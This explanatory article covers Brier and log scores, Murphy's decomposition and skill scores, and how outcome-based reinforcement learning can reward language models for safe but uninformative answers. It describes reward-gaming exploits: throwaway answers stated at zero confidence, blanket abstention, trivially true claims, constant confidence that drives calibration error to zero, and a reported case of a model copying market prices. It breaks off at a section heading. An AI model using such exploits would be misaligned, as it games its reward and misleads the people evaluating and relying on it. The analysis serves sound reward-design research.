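# Rewarding informative rather than trivially safe answers when training on verifiable outcomes

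## What makes an answer safe but uninformative?

Developers train many language models by scoring their answers against facts, such as whether a sum is correct, whether an event happened, or whether a sentence in a biography is true. This scoring is good at detecting wrong answers but worse at detecting answers that contain almost no information. Weather forecasters faced the same problem long before language models existed.

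Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and every evening a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain for the next day. This forecast is safe because it does rain on about 30% of days over a year, and the forecast is never badly wrong on any single day. It is uninformative because residents already know roughly how often it rains, and the figure is the same before a storm as before a clear day. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through nearly the same case, with rain on three days out of ten. Brier worried about forecasters studying the scoring system instead of the weather, since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than what the weather will do.

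A *safe answer* is one that scores acceptably whatever the facts are, because it contains little information. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, M and Karmakar (2026) call it a standing objection to training on outcomes that a model may learn to keep making vague claims, since probabilities near the average are never badly wrong. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, say only that rewards from outcomes alone may encourage this behaviour under some training setups.

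### From a checked fact to a training update

A verifiable outcome is a fact that does not depend on the model and that a program can use to score an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, contrasts rewards based on such outcomes with learned rewards, where a second model trained on human preferences judges something like helpfulness. Flattery has no effect on a program that checks whether the tests pass. But the guide's claim that verifiable rewards are hard to game holds only if the proxy equals the goal. In the rain case they differ, because the proxy is a good score against the rain gauge and the goal is to tell someone something about tomorrow.

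Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by sampling answers from it and reinforcing those verified as correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reward as 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The reward can also be a graded number. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a model state a probability *p* that a real event would happen and gave it a reward of −(*p* − *y*)², where *y* was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

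Training usually turns rewards into model updates with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then updates the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far a single step can move the model.

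Suppose the model gives four forecasts of rain, 10%, 30%, 30% and 70%, and the day stays dry. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.09 and −0.49, with a mean of −0.17. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71, so the update pushes the model towards "10%" and strongly away from "70%". If it had rained, the update would have pushed the model towards "70%" and away from "10%". This noise averages out only over many days, leaving the effect of any real relationship between the forecasts and the weather.

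The algorithm compares an answer with the model's other answers to the same question, not with what an uninformed person would have said. If all four answers are "30%", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whatever the outcome.

### Scoring a probability

The squared gap in that reward is the *Brier score*, averaged over questions; lower is better, and trainers put a minus sign in front to turn it into a reward. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

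The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. If a forecaster says 0% and it rains, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the log score is infinite.

Both are *proper scoring rules*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition: a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25. The absolute difference between forecast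 and outcome is not a proper score, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%. Whether higher or lower scores count as better is a convention, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most of the more recent literature treats lower ones as better.

The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the event happens, such as 0.3 if it rains on 30 days out of 100. Meteorologists call a forecast that always gives the base rate, using nothing specific to the day, a climatology forecast. In Brier's example, that forecast scores 0.21 (0.42 on his scale). Forecasting 20% every day scores slightly worse, at 0.22, so a forecaster gets some credit for knowing the climate. Ten actual forecasts he tabulated, which varied from day to day, scored better, at about 0.10.

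*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on seven in ten of the days when they said 70%. Xu and colleagues note that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that roughly 30% of such events should fail to happen. But a climatology forecast is perfectly calibrated too, so calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative.

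A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose a builder can cover a site for the night for $400, and rain on an uncovered site does $1,000 of damage. Covering the site saves money on average when the chance of rain is above 40%. If it rains on 30% of nights, a forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated, but the builder never covers the site and loses $300 a night on average. Another forecaster says 80% on a third of the nights and 5% on the rest, and is right about both figures. The builder then covers the site only on the 80% nights, and the average cost drops to about $167. Both forecasters have an expected calibration error of zero, so this measure, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, can't distinguish them. They differ in resolution, the extent to which different forecasts go with different frequencies of rain. Brier also noted that a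 good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish usefulness, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

### Four safe answers

The forecaster in the town controls only a number. Language models can often also choose which answer to give, whether to answer at all, and what to talk about, and each of these choices gives them another way to be safe but uninformative.

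**The base-rate probability** is a safe answer when someone else has fixed the question and the event, and the model supplies only the probability. A proper scoring rule gives the most protection in this case. A model that estimates 80% but reports a base rate of 30% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.25, the square of the difference between the two probabilities. In theory, then, the base rate is the best report only for a model with no better information. It is still attractive because its worst-case loss is smaller, at 0.49 for reporting 30% compared with 0.64 for reporting 80%.

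A model can give a **throwaway answer** when it answers in its own words and then states its confidence that the answer is correct. The score depends on whether that confidence matches the answer's correctness, and the model can choose an answer it knows is wrong. Asked for the year of a minor treaty, it can reply "3000, confidence 0%" and get a perfect Brier score of zero, while an honest guess with even odds of being correct would lose 0.25. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about their own reward, which therefore rewards correctness as well as calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same exploit for rewards based on the log score, where wrong answers at near-zero confidence shrink the calibration penalty and get around the demand for accuracy. The exploit requires an open-ended question, because answering "no, confidence 0%" to a yes-or-no question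 is equivalent to answering yes.

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that "I don't know" isn't counted as one. Whether a model benefits from declining depends on how the designer scores it. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty for a wrong answer is −9, it should decline unless it is more than 90% sure. On hard questions it may then decline nearly every time, which gives it a low error rate but also low coverage, the share of questions it answers. Turtel and colleagues wanted a forecast every time, so during training they gave a missing probability the maximum loss of 1. In their evaluation they gave it a loss of 0.25, the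 same as for a forecast of 50%. Even with this smaller loss, a model in the rainy town would do better to say "30%" than to give no forecast.

A model writing a long answer chooses which claims to make, so it can stick to claims that are true but trivial. A common score for such answers is factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty both get perfect precision, though the single fact is far easier to produce. Counting the facts doesn't fully fix this because, in their example, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would be factual and detailed but useless.

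Requiring honest probabilities doesn't prevent safe but uninformative answers either. A model that is 99% sure of a platitude has an expected Brier score of about 0.01, while one that is 60% sure of something interesting has an expected score of 0.24, even though both report their confidence honestly and lower scores are better. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities for a given claim but doesn't determine which claim to make. M and Karmakar propose having a system assign probabilities to claims that are then checked against real outcomes, and they acknowledge that an agent that picks its own claims could still pick easy ones.

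A safe reply can be the best one available. For a fair coin, 50% is the right forecast, and "I don't know" is the right reply to a question nobody could answer from the information at hand. Such replies are honest unless the model could have said more, in which case they are evasive. A single answer rarely shows whether the model could have said more, so a test has to compare the answer with what the model could have said or with what an uninformed forecaster would have said.

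### The opposite error

Simply rewarding boldness does not make answers informative. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward already favours boldness, and it leads to guessing, because a lucky guess earns the same 1 as a well-founded answer and a refusal earns the same 0 as a blunder. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of RLVR. In the rainy town, a model that has no idea about tomorrow does best under such a reward by predicting "no rain" every day, which is right 70% of the time. Its Brier score would be 0.30, worse than the 0.21 of the forecaster who always says 30%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness is not a proper scoring rule, and that a model trained on it is likely to be overconfident.

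Grading can also discourage informative answers that don't state a probability. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, for example by answering a question about a date with "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer may well be true and narrows the date considerably, but a grader that accepts only the exact date gives it no credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that errors are worse than abstentions and that strategic guessing improves accuracy but produces more errors.

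Rewarding a model for departing from the base rate also fails if the bonus ignores whether the model had evidence for doing so. Suppose the base rate is 30%, and a designer tries to discourage constant forecasts of 30% by adding 0.4 times the distance between the forecast and 0.3 to the Brier reward. Without the bonus, a model with no information about tomorrow's weather maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 30%, which earns −0.21. With the bonus, its best forecasts are 10% and 50%, which both earn −0.17. Its forecasts can now vary from day to day and look more informative, even though it has no more information about the weather than before.

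## How does the Brier score separate calibration from information?

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score because the stated probabilities are wrong or because they contain little information. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms that separate these two problems. His derivation was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the same result in a few lines of school algebra.

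We can group *N* yes-or-no questions by their forecast. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ questions with forecast *p*ₖ, and a fraction *f*ₖ of them turn out to be yes. The base rate over all the questions is *b*.

Within one group, a fraction *f* of the questions score (1 − *p*)² and the rest score *p*². Their average is

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pf* + *f* = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The term (*p* − *f*)² is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. The term *f*(1 − *f*) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, and it stays the same no matter which single forecast the group gets.

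The Brier score is the average of this expression over the groups, with each group weighted by its size. The average of *f* is *b*, and the average of *f*² is *b*² plus the variance of *f* around *b*. The average of *f*(1 − *f*) is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus that variance, which gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² | How far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies |
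| Resolution | Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)² | How far the observed frequencies in the groups are from the base rate |
| Uncertainty | *b*(1 − *b*) | How variable the outcomes are |

The name "reliability" is misleading because a high reliability term means poor calibration. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same three terms from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcomes into the variance within groups and the variance between them. Resolution is the variance between groups, so it can never exceed the uncertainty.

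The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 when half the answers are yes and zero when all the answers are the same. A forecaster can't change it if someone else sets the questions, but a model that picks its own claims can lower it by making only obviously true ones. The model can then get an excellent Brier score with zero resolution.

### Three forecasters

Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions turn out to be yes. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for anyone who forecasts them.

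Forecaster A assigns a probability of 0.3 to every question. All the questions fall into one group, whose observed frequency is 0.3, so both reliability and resolution are zero and the Brier score is 0.21.

Forecaster B assigns a probability of 0.1 to 500 questions, 50 of which resolve yes, and 0.5 to the other 500, 250 of which resolve yes. Both probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the reliability term is zero. Each group's frequency is 0.2 away from the base rate of 0.3, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.17.

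Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same two groups, so the resolution is again 0.04, but C says 0.0 and 0.8. These probabilities are off by 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in the other, so the reliability term is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. The Brier score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.22, which is worse than A's.

C knows as much about the questions as B does, and still loses to a forecaster who knows only the base rate. In general, a forecaster beats the base rate only if the resolution is larger than the reliability term. (The Brier skill score expresses the margin as a fraction of the base-rate forecast's loss.)

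Siegert shows that reliability and resolution are also differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the original forecasts' score minus their score after recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. Recalibrating C gives B, so C's reliability is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05. Resolution is the base-rate forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04.

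If the reward in training were minus the Brier score, C could raise its reward by 0.01 by saying 0.3 every time, or by 0.05 by keeping the two groups and correcting the numbers. Both changes bring the reliability term to zero, so we can't tell from better calibration after training which one the model made. We can tell from the resolution, which falls to zero with the first change and stays at 0.04 with the second.

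Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the same split exists for every strictly proper score. With the log score, A gets 0.61 and B gets 0.51. C's score is infinite because 50 of the questions to which C gave zero probability of yes resolved yes. Bröcker also showed that a better-informed forecaster always does at least as well when both forecasters are calibrated, but that this need not hold when they aren't, because poor reliability can cancel out better resolution.

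### How to get a perfect calibration error by saying nothing

Machine learning papers usually report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort forecasts into bins, measure the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. ECE resembles the reliability term but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and it doesn't measure resolution. In the example, A and B both have an ECE of zero, like the builder's two forecasters, while C has an ECE of 0.2. A therefore scores much better than C, even though A's forecasts are less informative on every question.

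The trick also works when a model states confidence in its own answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that always predicting the overall accuracy on a dataset pushes ECE towards zero, but doesn't do the same for the Brier score. They found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine families of language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they want every benchmark to publish a calibration score next to its main one. If that score were ECE alone, a model could do well by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

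A constant confidence can have a low ECE even if it doesn't exactly match the model's accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.04, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

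*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) recommends reading ECE together with the distribution of confidences and a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. It treats a model whose confidences cluster in a narrow range as uncalibrated for practical purposes. The advice is sound, but "uncalibrated" is the wrong label, because such a model may be perfectly calibrated and probably lacks resolution instead.

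### Sharpness and ranking are different from resolution

*Sharpness* is how concentrated or extreme the forecasts are. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of forecast researchers, describes it as the tendency to predict extreme values and stresses that it is a property of the forecasts only. Measuring it therefore doesn't require knowing the outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, one simple measure is the variance of the stated probabilities.

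*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half a win. For forecasts of events, the bet is that a question that turned out to be yes was given a higher probability than one that turned out to be no. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

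Three more forecasters help show the differences. D sorts the questions into the same two groups as B but hedges, forecasting 0.29 for one and 0.31 for the other. E forecasts 0.0 or 0.8 at random, 500 times each, and the answer is yes for 150 questions in each group. F swaps B's forecasts for the two groups.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Variance of forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
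|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.0 and 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.29 and 0.31 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.206 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| E | 0.0 and 0.8, at random | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

E is as sharp as C but has no resolution, because the event occurs equally often after both of E's forecasts. F has the same resolution as B, even though F's forecasts point in the wrong direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who says 1 whenever the answer is no and 0 whenever it is yes. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. AUROC does depend on direction, and is below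 0.5 for F.

D matters most for the question of safe answers because it has the same information as B but hedges so much that it almost conceals it. Its resolution is still the full 0.04, and the hedging worsens only the reliability term, as underconfidence. Resolution measures what someone with a record of past outcomes could extract from the forecasts, which may be far more than a reader gets by taking them at face value. The builder who covers a site when the chance of rain is above 40% would never cover it based on D's forecasts, and would lose as much money as with A. A resolution of zero is therefore good evidence that a forecaster is uninformative, but a high resolution doesn't rule out hedging.

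Papers use the word "sharpness" inconsistently. Bröcker notes that some people use it for the resolution term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* uses it for uncertainty minus resolution, which gets smaller as forecasts become more informative.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets out the well-known principle that forecasters should maximise sharpness, in the sense used here, subject to calibration. The argument starts from a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. For each one, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast the exact distribution that produced the outcome. A climatological forecaster ignored μ and always forecast a normal distribution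 with mean 0 and variance 2, which is correct for all the outcomes taken together.

Gneiting and colleagues then applied a standard calibration check, which records where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The ideal and climatological forecasters both passed, as did two others whose forecasts had errors built in. The check couldn't distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, but sharpness could, because the ideal forecaster's distributions had half the variance.

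For yes-or-no questions, the condition "subject to calibration" makes the variance of the forecasts equal to the resolution, because a calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities equal the observed frequencies. The table shows this for A and B. Without calibration, variance and resolution can differ. C's forecasts have four times the variance of B's but contain no more information, so rewarding sharpness alone would favour C and E equally.

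### Bins and small samples

Murphy's identity is exact only if every group contains identical forecasts. A model that gives probabilities as precise as 0.37 or 0.62 may rarely repeat one, so researchers usually group its forecasts into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binning adds two terms to the sum, one for the variance of the forecasts within each bin and one for their covariance with the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the sum of the three usual terms was as much as 25% higher.

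Bins can also erase information. If one bin runs from 0.2 to 0.4, both of D's forecasts fall into it. The bin's average forecast and observed frequency are both 0.3, so D appears to have zero reliability and zero resolution, like A. Stephenson and colleagues propose adding the two extra terms to resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to bin width. Siegert's method of score differences includes them in reliability instead. The split of a binned score between calibration and information therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice.

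Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If every forecast is unique, each group contains one question and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The measured resolution then reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty, even if the forecasts are random numbers.

Less extreme cases have a milder version of this fault. Suppose a forecaster with no information spreads 100 questions at random over ten different probabilities, ten questions each, and the base rate is 0.3. Chance alone makes the groups' frequencies differ, and the measured resolution averages about 0.019, nearly half of B's. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that small samples bias the reliability term upward and uncertainty downward, and can bias resolution in either direction. For instance, a perfect forecaster's measured resolution equals the measured uncertainty, so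 it is slightly too low. Their correction reduces these biases, but they showed that no decomposition can remove them completely.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that, for the same reason, the usual calculation overstates how much recalibrating would improve a forecaster's score. It corrects the forecasts using observed frequencies, then scores them on the same outcomes those frequencies came from, so a fair test needs new questions.

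### What a single forecast can hide

Even with unlimited data, the decomposition compares only groups that the forecaster has already separated. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of them have it, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The forecast would then be off by 40 percentage points for each subgroup.

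*Grouping loss* is the loss from giving the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ. For the Brier score, it is the average of (*q* − *f*)², where *q* is the true probability given everything in the input and *f* is how often the event occurs among all cases with the same forecast. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition of the expected score into calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible loss that no forecaster could avoid. Calibration loss is Murphy's reliability term, so grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to uncertainty minus resolution.

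B assigns a probability of 0.5 to 500 of the questions. If these are all true coin flips, no forecaster could do better on them. But someone who reads the questions properly might be able to tell that 250 are certain to be yes and 250 are certain to be no. B's Brier score is 0.17 either way, but in the second case 0.125 of it is grouping loss. Murphy's three terms are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether B's forecasts could have been more informative.

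Grouping loss is hard to measure because the true probabilities are unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound by dividing cases with the same forecast into groups by their features and comparing how often the event occurs in each group. In the example, dividing the questions that A forecasts at 0.3 into B's two groups gives frequencies of 0.1 and 0.5, so A's grouping loss is at least 0.04. Using this method, the researchers found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to language models' confidence in their answers, comparing error rates between subgroups of answers with the same confidence.

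Binning also distorts this measurement, because merging different forecasts into one bin makes the true probabilities inside it more varied and so inflates the grouping loss. The estimator therefore subtracts the part that binning created. The result is still only a lower bound, because if a division misses the relevant feature, the frequencies are equal on both sides and the loss goes undetected.

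## What does a skill score measure, and against which reference forecast?

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May that year, Finley rated 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table, treating "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado.

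| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were correct 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

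The tornado warnings had lowered Finley's percentage of correct forecasts. Replacing all 100 of them with "no tornado" would have gained 72 correct forecasts and lost 28. But the warnings were informative, because a tornado followed 28% of them, about 15 times the base rate of 1.8%.

Gilbert proposed ignoring the 2,680 easy successes and dividing the hits by all the cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. This gives Finley 28/123, or 0.228. Someone who never forecasts a tornado gets zero. Gilbert then corrected for lucky hits. If Finley had scattered 100 warnings at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have been hits. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction lowers the score to 0.216. Meteorologists still use this measure and now call it the "equitable threat score".

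The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and that the rest were random. Peirce's score is the infallible forecaster's share, which equals the fraction of tornadoes that had a warning (the hit rate) minus the fraction of tornado-free cases that had one, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Always warning and never warning both score zero. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* notes that for rare events this score tends towards the hit rate. It therefore favours frequent warnings, and one more warning raises it on average whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate of 1.8%. A warning raises percentage correct on average only if the chance is above 50%.

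The mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied Gilbert's allowance for luck to the percentage correct. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would be right 94.7% of the time, and Finley made about 36% fewer errors than that, which is a skill of about 36%. Someone who never warned would have made 51 errors to Finley's 95, which gives Finley a skill of −86%. Only the reference forecast differs between the two calculations. Doolittle didn't recommend the corrected percentage, and said that removing chance from such figures "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

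### The Brier skill score

*Skill* is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total gain that was possible. A perfect Brier score is zero, so the formula is

Brier skill score = 1 − BS/BS_ref,

where BS is the forecaster's Brier score and BS_ref is the reference's score on the same questions. A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who only equals the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

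If the reference always gives the base rate of those same questions, its Brier score is Murphy's uncertainty term. Substituting Murphy's decomposition for BS gives

Brier skill score = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

Among the forecasters in the previous section, A, who always said 30%, has a skill score of zero, and B, who was calibrated, has 0.04/0.21, or 19%. C, who exaggerated, has −5%, and D, who hedged, has 2%. B, C and D have equal resolution, but their skill scores differ because the score is computed from the probabilities as stated, without correcting for exaggeration or hedging.

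If we read Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, their Brier score is 0.034, while the base rate would have scored 0.018, so the same formula gives a skill of about −90%. If we replace those probabilities with the observed frequencies, 28% after a warning and 0.9% otherwise, the skill is 14%. The forecasts were therefore informative, but 100% and 0% were too extreme. Doolittle had got the same 0.142 in 1885 from a different measure of association, which equals resolution divided by uncertainty for a two-by-two table.

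If the reference instead always says 50%, its Brier score is 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions, so A gets a skill of 16% for saying 30% every time. If only 5% of the answers were yes, a forecaster who always said 5% would get 81%. Skill against 50% therefore depends heavily on how unevenly the answers split between yes and no.

Using the base rate of the test questions has a drawback too, because nobody knew it when the forecasts were due. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton complained in 1889 that Gilbert's score used frequencies from the forecast period instead of an earlier one. Suppose past records suggested rain on 20% of days and it then rained on 30%. Always forecasting 20% scores 0.22, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting 30%, so using the historical rate as the reference raises B's skill from 19% to 23%. The sample's own base rate is always the hardest constant forecast to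 beat. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that using it in small samples can make forecasters look less skilful than they are, and they prefer a base rate from independent data.

### How mixing questions creates skill

Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where the best anyone can do to forecast the weather is to know each island's climate. One island is warmer, but the temperature on each varies at random from day to day. The researchers simulated 40,000 days, drawing each island's forecasts and weather independently from that island's temperature distribution, and asked whether the temperature would be above zero. When they pooled the islands, the Brier skill score was positive, and it rose as the difference between the two climates grew.

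Suppose there are two equally large classes of questions, and the answer is yes for 5% of one class and 95% of the other. A forecaster who knows only each question's class forecasts 5% or 95% accordingly, and gets a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in each class. A reference forecast of the class's own base rate gets the same score, so the skill within each class is zero. When the classes are pooled, half the answers are yes, so the reference forecast is 50% and its score is 0.25. The pooled skill is therefore 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81.

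AUROC has the same problem. It is 0.95 for the pooled questions, although the forecaster can't rank any two questions in the same class.

The 0.81 is correct, and the forecaster did separate the classes, but on the islands this only required knowing which island the question was about. In a set of questions about world events, it may only require noticing that world records are rarely broken within a month, while an interest rate is about as likely to rise as to fall. A model that learns such regularities has learned something true, but it still can't predict which record is about to be broken.

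The obvious remedy is to use each class's own base rate as the reference. In the example, BS_ref then falls to 0.0475 and the skill falls to zero. Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature above the island's own median.

Even when each class of questions has its own reference forecast, the classes may not count equally. Suppose a forecaster has a skill of 50% on questions where half the answers are yes, and no skill on an equal number of questions where 2% of the answers are yes. Averaging the two skills gives 25%. Averaging the Brier scores first and then computing the skill gives 46%, because the reference's loss is much larger on the first group, which gives that group more weight. Neither method is wrong, but a reader needs to know which one an evaluation used.

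These effects can be large. For 25 winters of rainfall forecasts in the United States, Hamill and Juras got an equitable threat score of about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar climates separately and averaged the results. They advise checking that a climatology forecast scores zero, as it should, before using any metric. Mixing different kinds of questions also affects Murphy's decomposition. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that such decompositions generally assume one class of event, such as rain or no rain, and don't readily apply to tournaments on many topics.

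### What beating each reference shows

A forecaster who beats climatology knows more than how often the event happens, though perhaps not much more. JWGFVR list random chance, climatology and persistence as the usual unskilled references. *Persistence* means forecasting that the latest observation will repeat.

Suppose that in the town where it rains on 30% of days, it rains on 65% of the days after a wet day and on 15% of the days after a dry one. A forecaster who always predicts the same weather as the day before, with full confidence, gets a Brier score of 0.21, the same as climatology. But a forecaster who says 65% after a wet day and 15% after a dry one scores 0.158, a skill of 25% against climatology, using only the previous day's weather. To test whether a forecaster can predict changes in the weather, the reference forecast has to use the previous day's weather too.

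Language models can do well on many forecasting questions by assuming that nothing will change. For example, ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked in September 2025 whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The benchmark supplies the current value with such questions, so a model can make that assumption without looking anything up.

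A market price is a much harder reference to beat, because traders have already used the base rate, the current state of affairs and the news. Consistently beating it suggests that a forecaster found something the traders missed, provided the forecaster didn't have later news. Failing to beat it proves little, because a model that copies the price and adds nothing gets the same score as one that matches the market without seeing the price. The second model has worked out as much as the traders did, so its forecasts are very informative.

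Copying the price is therefore a safe answer whenever the price is in the prompt. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found models doing this on ForecastBench in 2025, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. It was also the best model on market questions at the time.

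When the reference is a crowd, a skill score depends on whether the comparison is with the crowd's average member or its combined forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus publishes a community prediction, a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this median does better than most of the users who contribute to it, so copying it would earn a decent score. For this reason, many Metaculus tournaments hide it for the first part of the time a question is open.

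### How AI forecasting benchmarks choose

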